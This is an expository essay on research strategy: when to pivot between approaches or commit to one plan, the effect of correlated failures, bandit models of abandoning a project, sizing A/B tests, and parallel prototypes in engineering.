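# Many small trials and repeated pivots on hard research problems: how often they succeed, compared with one large plan

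## Pivots, long shots and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

Researchers with limited time and money can approach a hard problem by trying many ideas briefly and dropping the ones that fail, or by working on one large plan for years. This choice comes up in drug development, basic science, start-up companies and research on AI safety. It is difficult because nobody knows at the start which ideas can work, or whether any of them can. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, distinguishes such problems from exercises, which have a clear method of solution.

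Suppose a laboratory has money for five years and twenty ideas for making a material with some unusual property, such as superconductivity. Each idea is an *approach*, a line of attack that may or may not be able to solve the problem. A *trial* is one bounded test of an approach, and it ends in success, failure or an unclear result. If the laboratory splits its money equally among the ideas, it can run twenty trials of three months each. A *pivot* is a switch from one idea to another after work on the first has started. The word also covers larger moves, as when a whole group leaves one research area for another. The alternative is *commitment*, in which the laboratory puts most of its money into one idea for the full five years and plans no early exit. It can also mix the two strategies, for example by running short trials for a year and then spending four years on the best survivor.

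A *long shot* is an approach that its own backers think will probably fail but would be worth a great deal if it worked. *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* (Lo, 2021) gives rough figures for a typical anti-cancer compound. Developing and testing it costs about $200 million and takes ten years, with a 5% chance of success. A successful drug would be worth about $12.3 billion in the tenth year. The expected value is 5% of that, or $615 million, an average return of 11.9% a year, even though 95 projects in 100 return nothing. Some funders seek such bets. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, wrote in 2016 that it would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Now called Coefficient Giving, it expects some grants to have no impact and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

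To check a funder's guess that a project has a 10% chance of success, one needs a *base rate*, the share of all comparable attempts, including forgotten failures, that succeeded. If laboratories had tried 1,000 similar ideas and 20 had worked, the base rate would be 2%.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each of the laboratory's ideas has a 2% chance of working, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One trial fails with probability 0.98. Two trials both fail with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. If the chance of success on each try is p, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

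1 − (1 − p)^n

If twenty independent ideas each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 33%. With fifty ideas, it is about 64%. Fifty tries produce one success on average, but that average includes runs with two or three successes, and about 36% of runs have none.

Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, used the same formula to ask how many drug programmes an industry should run in parallel. At a success rate of 2%, it takes about 34 independent programmes to have a 50% chance of at least one success, and 114 to have a 90% chance. Returns diminish, since the 80 programmes after the first 34 add only 40 percentage points.

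If one success is all that matters to the laboratory, then by the formula the single five-year plan is the better choice only if its chance of working is above 33%. Five years of work might raise a sound idea's chance far above the 2% it would have in a three-month trial, but extra years don't help if the idea is wrong.

Backing more long shots also doesn't raise the expected return, though it makes the overall return more predictable. In Lo's example, an investor who backs 150 independent cancer projects instead of one must find $30 billion, and the expected return is still 11.9% a year. The standard deviation of the return, however, falls from 423.5% to 34.6%.

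The formula assumes that p stays the same from try to try, but in practice it often changes. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed repeated attempts in records of 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, start-ups with venture capital, and terrorist attacks. If only luck mattered, later attempts in a run of failures should be no better than the first. The penultimate attempt was better on average in all three records, although the evidence was weak for start-ups (p-value 0.06). Steady learning should also make runs of failure short, but many people got stuck, and the runs were longer than even pure chance would predict.

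### When all the approaches fail for the same reason

Independence is a stronger and more dangerous assumption than a constant p. The laboratory's ideas come from the same few people, who read the same papers and trust the same theory, so the ideas fail together if the theory is wrong.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that no approach on the laboratory's list can work, and that otherwise each try has a 5% chance of success. A single try then has a 2.5% chance overall. If the approaches can work, fifty tries give at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, so the overall chance is about 46%. Fifty fully independent tries, each with a 2.5% chance, would give at least one success about 72% of the time.

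| Number of tries | Independent tries at 2.5% | Same average rate, with a shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 32% |
| 50 | 72% | 46% |
| 200 | 99% | 50% |

The two columns start out the same and separate slowly, so someone who has seen only a few tries could easily miss the difference. With a shared cause of failure, the chance of success never passes 50%, however many tries the laboratory makes.

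In this case, fifty failures raise the probability that nothing on the list can work from 50% to about 93%, and lower the chance that the next try succeeds from 2.5% to about 0.4%. Wu models this kind of inference. Each approach is valid or flawed independently of the others, but they all share the difficulty of the problem, so a researcher who fails cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. For example, a developer of AI systems may not know which design would produce a new ability, or at what scale the ability would appear. In Wu's model, it can be best to return to an abandoned approach.

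How much a pivot helps depends on what the researcher switches to. Moving to the next idea on the same list leaves the shared risk in place. In the example, a fifty-first idea of the same kind raises the overall chance of success by about 0.2 percentage points, while an idea from an unrelated theory raises it by about 1.1 points, even though its own chance of success is only 2%. If the problem has no solution, only switching to a different problem helps.

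Lo shows how much correlation between projects can hurt a portfolio. With 150 independent drug projects, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least three successes is 98.18%. It drops to 89.3% if the outcomes of each pair of projects have a correlation of 10%, to 56.1% at 40%, and to 22.9% at 80%. A drug-industry executive whom Lo cites compares the industry to a third-grade soccer team, with all the players crowding around the ball. Companies have respectable reasons to crowd. Expertise in one kind of therapy is expensive to build, and the most exciting ideas tend to have recent scientific support, so spreading out can mean paying for ideas that look worse.

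The same arithmetic matters in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, any one of which would be enough, and each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai then compare seven real families of techniques against seven possible causes of failure, and tentatively conclude that several techniques share many of the causes. The comparison was theoretical, and nobody has measured the correlations. But the arithmetic supports their advice that a less reliable technique can deserve more research than a more reliable one if it fails under different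 conditions.

### Where a success rate comes from

All these calculations need a value for p, which nobody knows for a new idea. The usual substitute is the base rate in a *reference class*, the set of past attempts that a forecaster judges similar enough to the new one. For the laboratory, that might be all projects in materials science, all searches for superconductors, or all previous projects by the same staff. Each class would probably give a different number. Many philosophers of probability regard this old problem as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it.

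Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a practical three-step procedure for planners: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The class must be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, and meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The expert's memory of other teams was limited data, but it predicted the outcome far better than the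 team's plan did. Comparing a project with past cases works less well for long shots. Flyvbjerg concedes that good precedents are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may fail to predict the extreme outcomes that backers of a long shot hope for.

The story also shows that success rates depend on how success is defined. Kahneman's team completed its curriculum, so a count of finished projects would include it as a success, even though schools rarely used it. Yin and colleagues had to define success separately for each set of records. For scientists, it meant winning the grant, which happens before the research has shown whether the approach works. For start-ups, it meant a stock-market listing or a high-value sale within five years of the first venture investment, so a company that achieved either in year six would count as a failure.

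The success rate also depends on what is counted. About 4% of preclinical drug programmes lead to a licensed drug, but Hingorani and colleagues point out that this rate counts compounds. Once one company has succeeded with a drug against a particular protein, others often follow with similar drugs against it, and each new licence adds to the total. The rate per protein may be nearer 2%, which is the relevant figure for someone with an untested idea.

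Published articles also tend to leave out failures. Some journals offer Registered Reports, a format in which reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers do the work, so a disappointing result cannot prevent publication. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same outlets. In the Registered Reports, 56% of the main results were negative, compared with 4% in the ordinary articles. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, anyone who took the ordinary articles as a fair sample would think that scientific ideas almost always work.

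### Survivorship bias

Missing failures distort a comparison most when one strategy's failures are more likely to go unrecorded than the other's. *Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a strategy by its successes because the failures left no record. Suppose 100 laboratories pivot often, another 100 commit to one plan, and ten in each group succeed, so both strategies have a success rate of 10%. Most of the committed laboratories that failed shut down quietly, and a historian can trace only ten of the ninety. The historian therefore finds ten successes in twenty known cases, puts the success rate of commitment at 50%, and recommends it over pivoting. If the records of the failed pivoting laboratories had been lost instead, the historian would recommend pivoting just as confidently.

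Advice about persistence often draws on people who succeeded after many failures and leaves out those who failed as many times and then stopped. Krakovsky (2004) describes how Jerker Denrell, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, heard a seminar speaker praise serial entrepreneurs for refusing to give up and for winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly. The popular advice to focus on one core business has a similar weakness, since Kodak and Xerox were focused too and still struggled. The records that Yin and colleagues studied give this criticism some numerical support. The people and groups who never succeeded were about as numerous as those who did, to within an order of magnitude, and their runs of failure were about as long.

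### Exploration and exploitation

Researchers who study organisations and decision-making often discuss the choice in terms of *exploration*, trying uncertain options to learn about them, and *exploitation*, using the option that looks best now. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argued that an organisation needs both and that they compete for the same resources. An organisation that explores too much ends up with many undeveloped ideas and little skill at any of them, while one that exploits too much can get stuck with a tolerable method while better ones go untried. March also expected organisations to drift towards exploitation, because its rewards are more certain and arrive sooner, and each reward encourages more of the same. The laboratory explores when it runs its three-month trials and exploits when it scales up the best result. A laboratory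 that commits five years to one untested idea is also exploring rather than exploiting, but with a single, very expensive trial.

### Three questions for the comparison

The laboratory could settle its choice if it knew how often long shots work across all attempts, not only the famous ones; whether switching helps or the people who switch differ from the start from those who stay; and when one large plan does better than many small trials. A large plan might do better because a short trial is too weak to reveal a good idea, or because the parts of a solution are useless until all of them are built.

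## Mathematical models of when to abandon an approach

The laboratory in the earlier example gave each of its twenty ideas an arbitrary three months. A researcher whose idea has not worked yet must decide whether to give it more time or start on another. Economists study this decision with *bandit models*, which describe repeated choices among options whose rewards the chooser can learn only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.

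In Wu's model of problem solving, the solver starts with no approaches and can create one at any time at a fixed cost, c, which represents the work of thinking up an idea or setting up a project. Each new approach is valid with probability ν0 and otherwise flawed, and the solver cannot tell which. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one succeeds at a random time, at an average rate of λ. If λ is 1 per year, success takes a year on average. One success solves the problem, and a discount rate, r, determines how much less a later success is worth.

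Suppose the solver has put an amount of effort K into an approach without success. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the approach is valid is now

ν(K) = ν0·e^(−λK) / (ν0·e^(−λK) + 1 − ν0)

The term e^(−λK) is the chance that a valid approach would still have produced nothing after that much effort. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being valid and, if valid, succeeds at a rate of 1 a year. A valid approach would have a 13.5% chance of producing nothing in two years, so after two fruitless years the belief that it is valid falls to 0.5 × 0.135 / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5), or about 12%. After one fruitless year it is 27%. If valid approaches took four years on average to succeed, two fruitless years would lower the belief only to 38%.

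### When the solver knows how hard the problem is

Wu begins with a solver who knows λ. The best policy is to work on each approach up to a fixed amount of effort, K*, then start a new one and never go back. At K*, working a moment longer is worth as much as starting a new approach, after accounting for what starting requires. If the next approach fails too, the solver faces the same choice as before, so the reason for leaving the old one still holds.

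Solving Wu's equation for K* shows how long a solver should persist. In the starting case below, half of all approaches are valid, a valid approach succeeds at a rate of 1 per year, starting a new approach costs 5% of the value of success, and the discount rate is 10% per year. Each other row changes one of these figures.

| Case | Time on each approach |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 months |
| A new approach costs 10% of the value of success | 23 months |
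| Valid approaches succeed twice as fast | 10 months |
| 20% of approaches are valid | 17 months |
| 10% of approaches are valid | 25 months |
| Discount rate of 2% a year | 27 months |
| Discount rate of 100% a year | 11 months |
| Discount rate of 500% a year | 19 months |

In the starting case, the solver leaves an approach when belief in it has fallen from 50% to about 20%. The solver stays that long because each new approach has a start-up cost. Without this cost, the solver would drop each approach almost at once, since a fresh one would always have better odds. Wu proves that K* always rises with the start-up cost and falls with the speed of success.

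Time pressure can shorten or lengthen the time a solver spends on each approach. A very patient solver gains little from succeeding earlier, so stays with each approach for a long time. A somewhat impatient solver gains enough from an earlier success to justify switching sooner. An extremely impatient solver stays longer again, because they care more about delaying the effort of starting a new approach.

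Whether a larger reward encourages pivots depends on whether a pivot mainly requires money or time. *Dead Ends* (Sadler, 2017) presents an earlier model in which starting a new idea causes a delay instead of requiring a payment. Greater impatience then always lengthens the time spent on each idea. So does a larger reward, because the delay holds up a bigger prize. In Wu's model, a larger reward shortens that time because it makes the fixed start-up cost relatively smaller. In Sadler's model, impatient people with large rewards are slow because they stay too long on dead ends, while patient people with small rewards are slow because they give up too easily.

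The best time to abandon an approach depends less than one might expect on the chance that the approach is valid. In the table, cutting that chance from 50% to 20% adds only a month to the solver's stay. McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018), in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, studied a similar choice for a firm whose only alternative is to look for another project. As they explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, the best stopping time hardly depends on the probability of success when that is below about 50%. It depends instead on how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly successful ones finish. This helps people who back long shots, because they rarely know their odds but may know their own speed. In Wu's model, the rule weakens for very long shots. At 10%, the solver stays for 25 months, because most of the effort of starting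 now goes into flawed ideas and each new start is worth less.

Making projects easier to start should therefore lead to more pivots, and AI tools may do this. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who spend a fixed time discovering what a project is worth and then either drop it or develop it for publication. If language models shorten the discovery phase, the researchers' best response is to drop more projects and develop the rest less thoroughly, because their time has become more valuable. If the tools shorten the chores of publication, researchers drop fewer projects but still develop each one less. Only tools that speed up the optional later improvements lead to more thorough work. These results are theorems that assume researchers know a project's exact value at the end of the discovery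 phase, which is far more than Wu's solver knows.

### When failure may mean a bad idea or a hard problem

Wu's main results concern a solver who does not know λ. The problem is either easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed more slowly if it is hard. After a failure, the solver should switch if the approach is probably wrong, but give it more time if the problem is probably hard. Working on one approach also changes the solver's beliefs about the others, because the problem's difficulty affects them all.

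Wu proves that the best policy is then to return to abandoned approaches, and to work longer on each approach before starting another. The solver works on the first approach up to a threshold, then on the second up to the same threshold. If both have failed, the solver divides effort equally between them until each reaches a higher threshold, and only then starts a third. The solver brings the third level with the other two, works on all three equally up to a still higher threshold, and so on.

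In Wu's numerical example, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Valid approaches succeed at a rate of 2 per unit of time if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. A new approach costs 10% of the value of success, and the discount rate is 1. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divides effort between them until 2.25 and starts a third.

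Bayes' rule explains why the solver returns to the first approach. At time 1.06, that approach has a 41% chance of being valid, and the problem has a 60% chance of being hard. By time 2.12, the second approach has also failed, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 69%. The first approach now has a 43% chance of being valid, although nobody has worked on it since time 1.06, because the problem's difficulty has become a more likely explanation for its failure.

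The first approach's expected rate of success has slipped from 0.518 to 0.516 per unit of time, since a hard problem also means slower success. The expected rate for a completely new approach has dropped much more, from 1.05 to 0.98, and starting one would take additional resources. The first approach has therefore become more attractive only relative to a new one, and the solver returns to it briefly, adding about 6% to the time already spent.

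In Wu's model, a solver who was willing to start the first approach will always eventually be willing to start another, provided that valid approaches can eventually solve even a hard problem. This holds even if the solver would have refused to begin on a problem known to be hard. When a few approaches have failed for long enough, the most likely explanation is that all of them are flawed, and working on flawed approaches gives no evidence about the problem's difficulty. If the solver in the example had kept working on the first two approaches until each had received 5 units of effort, the probability that the problem was hard would have fallen from 69% back to 51%, close to its starting value.

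If a hard problem is impossible, further failures remain informative. Suppose again that the problem has a 50% chance of being hard and that 75% of approaches are valid. After one approach has failed for long enough that, if valid, it would surely have solved an easy problem, the probability that the problem is impossible is 80%. This rises to 94% after two such failures and 98% after three. At some point a new approach is no longer worth the cost of starting it, so the solver starts a limited number and then continues with those, since effort is free in the model. The laboratory with a shared cause of failure is in this position.

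The advice to persist and the advice to stop differ less in practice than they seem to. If a valid approach to a hard problem would take 1,000 years on average, the solver becomes optimistic again only after roughly 1,000 years of work. A researcher with a thirty-year career could treat such a problem as impossible.

### Other reasons to return or to stay too long

Uncertainty about a problem's difficulty is only one reason to return to an earlier idea. If some ideas look better than others from the start, Wu's solver tries the best ones first, and the remaining ideas get steadily worse. An earlier idea can then be a better choice than the next untried one, even when the solver knows exactly how hard the problem is.

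A deadline can have the same effect. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, model an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone before the money runs out. She can work on her first idea, which may be fundamentally flawed, or look for an alternative, which would take more time to turn into a solution. If she is optimistic and has plenty of time, she starts with the first idea, leaves it to look for an alternative, and returns to the first idea near the deadline, when it is too late to finish anything new. A tighter deadline can encourage her to search early. Greater confidence in the first idea discourages an early search, which can lower her overall chance of success.

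In Wu's model, an entrepreneur who bears the whole cost of each new approach but receives only part of the value of success also pivots too little. The entrepreneur tries fewer approaches, and spends longer on each, than would be best for the entrepreneur and the investor together. An investor who can commit to a schedule of shares may do best to offer the entrepreneur a larger share for early success, although growing pessimism about the problem can justify raising the share later.

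### The order of steps within a project

Wu treats an approach as a single block of work. Many projects consist of steps that must all succeed, and a researcher can often choose which to do first. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to begin with the easy steps and then reach a hard one that made the plan unworkable. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), he recommends starting with the steps that provide the most information per unit of time. These are not always the hardest steps, since some tasks are hard only because they are long.

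Suppose step A takes one week and succeeds 90% of the time, while step B takes three weeks and succeeds 40% of the time. If the researcher does A first, B follows in 90% of cases, so the project takes 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 weeks on average. If B comes first, the average is 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 weeks. The project has a 36% chance of success in either order, but a failed project takes less time on average when B comes first.

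Steinhardt considered this calculation impractical for long projects, because ten steps can come in more than 3.6 million orders. A shortcut is to divide the cost of each step by its probability of failure and begin with the lowest result. Step A scores 1 / 0.1 = 10 and step B scores 3 / 0.6 = 5, so B goes first. *Sequential testing of n-out-of-n systems* (Rostami, Creemers and colleagues, 2018) states this rule for testing machines that work only if every component works. The rule is exact when the steps are independent and can come in any order. It can fail when some steps must come before others, as animal tests of a drug must come before human tests.

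When only one of several alternative approaches needs to succeed, the researcher instead divides the time or money each test takes by its probability of success, and again starts with the lowest result. An idea that takes six months to test and has a 10% chance of working scores 60, while one that takes a month and has a 2% chance scores 50. The second idea should go first, even though it is less likely to work, because it can be ruled out quickly.

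Steinhardt's alternative method, sorting steps by how often failures would occur per hour of work, can give a different answer. For example, an easy task might take 30 minutes and succeed 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failure shows only at the end of a task, the easy one should go first, because that order saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the reverse. If failure can show at any moment, the hard task should go first by a small margin. Steinhardt notes that neither assumption is likely to be quite right, and that people can only guess at the probabilities.

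A larger gain may come from testing whether a step is feasible before doing it in full, which Steinhardt calls de-risking. Someone who needs a large dataset could download and inspect a few thousand examples before preparing the rest. In the example of steps A and B, if a one-day pilot revealed half of the cases in which B would fail, the average time would fall from 3.4 weeks to 2.7, assuming a five-day week.

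Steinhardt also warns against concluding too much from one failed trial, because an approach may have a thousand possible versions and the trial may have tested only one. In Wu's terms, a short trial of one version is a small amount of effort and should barely lower belief in the approach. Knowing why a trial failed is far more informative, because the reason can rule out many versions at once. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches to a problem before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason, although the data needed to see this had been available within a couple of weeks.

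The evidence that this method works is one person's experience. Steinhardt made little progress for more than a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average, but other habits changed at the same time.

### What the models assume

Wu's model assumes that the solver recognises success immediately. The belief formula depends on this, because a lack of observed success is evidence against an approach only if the solver would have noticed a success. If the solver overlooks half of all breakthroughs, two fruitless years lower the belief in the earlier example from 50% to 27%, not to 12%, and a solver who uses the original formula will abandon good approaches too soon. False successes are worse, since the solver stops work with a wrong answer and the model includes no way to discover the mistake. In *Sequential diagnosis of k-out-of-n systems with imperfect tests*,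 Wei, Talla Nobibon and Leus model machine tests that can pass a broken component or fail a working one, and testing continues until the verdict is accurate enough. A researcher can use this method only with some idea of how often the tests are wrong.

Wu's solver also knows the share of valid approaches, the possible speeds of success and the cost of a new start. The model assumes that old approaches stay unchanged and cost nothing to resume, but a real team may have dispersed. The solver in Wu's example returns to an old approach only briefly, so even a modest restarting cost could outweigh the benefit of returning. The solver can also stop at any moment, whereas many funders must fix the number and size of trials in advance.

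Real researchers may follow other rules. Zhuo (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Resource Allocation in Research Labs* that structural biology laboratories' choices resemble a simple bandit rule. The two AI agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) never abandoned a whole approach, even when their own reviews were negative.

The most important assumption for the comparison with large plans is that a valid approach is as likely to succeed in its first week as in any later one. Each week without success therefore lowers the estimated chance that the approach is valid. But many large projects cannot succeed until their parts are complete. If a telescope takes five years to build, two years without a discovery are no evidence about whether it will find anything, yet the formula would lower the estimated chance that it will from 50% to 12%. Wu extends the results to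 approaches that differ in speed, but the expected rate of success on an approach still never rises as work continues without success. The case for early pivots is therefore strongest where a good idea could show results at any time, and the models give little guidance on projects that can produce results only at the end.

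## Mathematical models of how many trials to run and how large to make them

Unlike Wu's solver, many laboratories must divide a fixed budget in advance. For the price of one thorough trial, they could run several rough ones, which would test more ideas but give less reliable answers.

Large internet companies run thousands of A/B tests a year, so they constantly have to choose how many trials to run and how large to make them. In an A/B test, a company shows the current version of a product to one randomly chosen group of users and a changed version to another, then compares how the groups behave. The number of users is limited, so a larger test of one idea leaves fewer users for testing others.

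### Fat tails and small tests

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, found that the best way for a company to divide its users among tests depends on how much of the total gain comes from rare, very good ideas. The distribution of gains has a *fat tail* if a few such ideas produce much of the total. If the tail is fat enough, the company should run many small tests, because even a small test can reveal an enormous improvement. If most good ideas are slight improvements, a very small test cannot distinguish them from noise. The company would then make the same decision whatever the result, so the test is worth almost nothing.

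An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives a simple argument for where the dividing line falls. Among very good ideas, the share worth more than x is proportional to x^(−α), so a lower coefficient α means a fatter tail. Ideas worth more than 14 units are a quarter as common as ideas worth more than 7 if α is 2, and one thirty-second as common if α is 5.

Suppose a test using all the users has a standard error, or typical error, of 1 unit. A cautious company adopts only ideas that score at least five standard errors above zero, so it almost certainly detects every idea truly worth more than 7 units. If it splits the users equally among four tests, the standard error of each doubles, and the company can reliably detect only ideas worth more than 14 units. Those ideas are rarer, but worth twice as much on average as the ideas above 7.

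| Tail coefficient α | How common ideas above 14 are, compared with ideas above 7 | Value of one quarter-size test, compared with the full-size test | Value of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

Splitting the users doubles the gain when α is 2 and cuts it by three quarters when α is 5. The two plans produce the same gain when α is 3, which is also the threshold in the full theorem. The theorem applies to very small tests and assumes that the average idea is slightly harmful, so the company needs evidence before adopting any idea.

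Even when the values of ideas have thin tails, several smaller tests can be better than one huge test. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, studied ideas whose values follow a normal distribution. Tests have a best size in this model, and a company does best by running as many tests of that size as its users and ideas allow. For example, suppose ideas are worth −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a test on one batch of users has a standard error of 1. With ten batches, their formula gives an expected gain of 0.07 from one test that uses all ten, 0.25 from ten tests of one batch each, and 0.004 from a hundred tests of a tenth of a batch each.

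Sudijono and colleagues concluded that Netflix should test many more ideas with fewer users each if extra tests cost nothing, even though the company's results fit normal curves. Smaller tests can therefore be better even without fat tails, provided the current tests are larger than optimal.

### What Microsoft Bing's experiments showed

The 2018 draft applied the model to 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The average test lasted 11 days and involved about 19 million users. The main measure was the proportion of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average change was 0.001%. The best idea produced a measured gain of 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the average.

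Azevedo and colleagues estimated a tail coefficient of 1.15 for this measure, well below 3. Their later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), used 1.31. The best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains, according to a later version of the paper quoted in Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*.

With tails this fat, Bing's tests were larger than they needed to be. In the draft's calculations, a test on 1 million users produces 75% of the gain of a test on 20 million. Twenty small tests would therefore produce 15 times the gain of one large test, if Bing had enough equally good ideas. More realistically, testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would raise the total gain by 18.49% in the draft and 17.05% in the later version. Some of those extra ideas already existed, because preliminary checks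 in parts of Bing had eliminated about 20% of the ideas engineers had developed. Those checks seemed to predict test results poorly.

The recommendation depends on the measure, however. For two measures of users' long-run engagement, the estimated coefficients were 4 and 3.79, which favour large tests. Bing's engineers considered these measures more important but rarely used them for decisions because changes in them are hard to detect. The draft also warns against applying its estimates to newer products or to quite different work, such as anti-poverty programmes.

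A few big winners can earn a large share of profits even when the tails are not fat in the sense the theorem requires. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the most profitable 10% of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits in various samples. But the log-normal distribution it describes eventually thins out faster than any tail with a fixed coefficient, so the theorem would not favour the very smallest tests. Laboratories may also have a different aim from Bing, which can adopt every good idea and add up the gains. A laboratory looking for one solution may gain little from a second.

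### Low success rates and false wins

A company that runs many tests will also adopt some ideas that do nothing. The share of wins that are false in this way depends on how many of the tested ideas work and on the *power* of the tests, the chance that a test detects an idea that works. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected published success rates and calculated what this share would be.

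| Source of the estimate | Ideas that succeed | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

These estimates are rough because companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. They also come from changes to working products, most of them small, so they are a poor guide to how often long shots succeed.

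Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. Under a common standard of evidence, 2.5% of useless ideas pass by luck, so the 900 useless ideas produce about 22 false wins. If the tests have 80% power, they also find 80 of the good ideas, and 22% of the wins are false. If the company makes the tests much smaller and their power drops to 20%, they find only 20 good ideas but still produce about 22 false wins, so more than half of the wins are false. The same arithmetic applies to medical trials with too few patients.

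The share of false wins can be high. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) analysed hundreds of experiments with public-health advertisements. If organisations had expanded every campaign that passed the usual 5% significance threshold, about a quarter of the apparent successes would have been false when measured by knowledge, and about three quarters when measured by importance.

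Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find, because a slight improvement reaches statistical significance only when chance inflates the estimate. One published test, based on 919 visits to a website, found that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, tested rounded buttons on three other sites, each with more than 1.9 million users. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was clearly different from zero.

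In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi and colleagues advise companies not to start tests with low power. This seems to contradict the case for small tests, although Alex Deng co-wrote both papers. The papers differ partly in what they count as small. A reduced test at Bing would still have a million users, whereas the main cautionary example in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* is a test with 157 visitors and a reported gain of 337%.

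The rest of the difference comes from the cost of adopting an idea, which is wasted if the idea is useless. In the 2019 overview's model of Bing, a company with no adoption costs should accept any result that a useless idea would match or beat less than 32% of the time. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01% gain in quality is worth, the limit drops to 0.85%. A laboratory that plans to spend four years on the best idea to survive its trials commits far more by adopting it, so it needs much stronger evidence than a website does.

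Strict standards can favour larger tests over more tests. In the model of *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), putting extra users into a new test does more good than adding them to existing tests of adequate size, as long as at least about 0.8% of useless ideas pass the standard. Under a stricter standard, enlarging the existing tests may be better.

Retesting the winners often takes fewer resources than making every first test large. In the example with 80% power, a second test of the 102 or so winners would leave 64 good ideas and, on average, fewer than one false win. With 20% power in both tests, only four of the original 100 good ideas would remain, so retesting cannot make up for first tests that miss most of the good ideas.

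### Nelson's model of parallel approaches

Online tests are cheap at every stage, whereas engineering approaches are often cheap to explore but very expensive to complete. A developer can therefore explore several and complete only one. The economist Richard Nelson modelled this strategy in 1961 using a new fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer restates.

Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. Completing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while completing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The developer builds all the prototypes at once, then completes a good design if there is one and a poor one otherwise.

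| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Expected cost if each month is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

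A second prototype costs $10 million and saves an average of $12 million in later development. The third saves only $7.2 million and the fourth $4.3 million, because an extra prototype helps only if all the earlier ones are poor, which becomes less likely with each one added. Two prototypes are best if time has no value, and three are best if a month is worth $1 million. The calculation treats the designs as independent.

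Scherer points out that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, which is to build one prototype at a time and stop at the first good one. With at most three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but it takes 65.7 months. It is the best of these plans if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about $0.5 million.

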